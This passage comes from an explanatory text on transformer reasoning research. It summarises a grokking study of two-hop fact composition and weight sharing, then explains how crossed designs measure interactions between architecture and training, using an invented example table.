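*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where training and architecture both mattered. The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities and on conclusions that each combine two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born. The models had to give the answer without writing down the middle step. In training, 5 per cent of the facts appeared only on their own, never in a conclusion.

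After about 14,000 steps, the model had fitted its training data but answered at most 9.2 per cent of new combinations of the other facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them, a late improvement that researchers call *grokking*. But it never learned to combine two of the reserved facts, even after 2 million steps. Larger models learned faster but still failed on the reserved facts.

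When the task was instead to compare two entities by an attribute such as age, long training led to success on the reserved facts too.

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the model looks up each fact. In the example, it would find Michelle in the lower layers and her year of birth in the upper ones. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, but training doesn't lead them to store facts that the training examples never use that way. To compare two ages, the model looks up both in the lower layers at the same time, so one copy of each is enough.

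They then made the last four layers share their weights with the first four, so that both halves of the network held the same facts. The model began to combine the reserved facts too, although much later than the others. Wang and colleagues blame the original failure on the transformer's design, which keeps each layer's memory separate. But an ordinary transformer could hold the same weights in both halves, so sharing them made the solution easier to find without expanding what the network could compute.

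Changing the data would probably also have worked. The model could use the other 95 per cent of facts in new combinations after training on some combinations of them, so adding a few combinations of the reserved facts should have trained the upper layers to store them. The data also affected how much training the model needed. With 18 combined facts for every single fact, it answered 96.7 per cent of new combinations correctly before it had finished fitting its training data.

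In later work, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that in transformers with shared weights, the circuit present after grokking may not carry over to new facts as expected. It also reports that models follow the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking, whereas Wang and colleagues concluded that their models had mostly memorised the answers at first. Others have also studied the same task, and *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) cites concurrent work by Kohli and colleagues on transformers that use the same layers repeatedly.

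### Crossing architectures with training regimes

Long training alone did not teach the model to combine the reserved facts. Shared weights with short training would not have done so either, since the skill appeared so late. The two changes worked only together, which statisticians call an *interaction*. To measure one, researchers can use a *crossed design*, in which they train every architecture under every training regime. With two designs, A and B, and two lengths of training,

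interaction = (B long − B short) − (A long − A short)

where each term is a success rate. The table gives two invented examples.

| | A, short | A, long | B, short | B, long | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 0 points |
| Effects that depend on each other | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80 points |

In the first example, design B adds 30 points under either kind of training, and long training adds 20 points with either design. It makes sense to attribute 30 of the 50 points between the worst and best results to the architecture. In the second example, switching to B adds 80 points under long training, and switching to long training adds 80 points with B. These effects add up to 160 points, but the gap is 80, so it can't be divided into separate shares for architecture and training.

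The multiplication study tested three of the four combinations of depth and written working, leaving out only 12 layers trained with written working. A study by He and colleagues varied both depth and written steps. Without steps, the number of layers determined how long an input a model could handle, while with steps four layers were enough for every length they tried. The number of layers a skill needs can therefore depend on the training, and the same may be true of the minimum size that Zhao and colleagues found for addition.

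Each cell needs many random seeds. With 20 runs per cell and success rates near 50 per cent, the standard error of the interaction is about 22 percentage points, so an interaction smaller than about 45 points could easily be due to chance. The training regimes also have to be fair to each architecture. If every run uses a step size chosen for transformers, another architecture may fail for that reason alone.

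To explain a gap between two skills, researchers also have to test both skills under every combination of architecture and training, since a change such as extra layers can help one skill and harm the other. The experiments by Baherwani and colleagues include most of what this test needs, but they varied the heads and layers on artificial tasks and the early training data on language. Crossing these changes in one set of language models would show whether a model with more heads gains less from early training on brackets.
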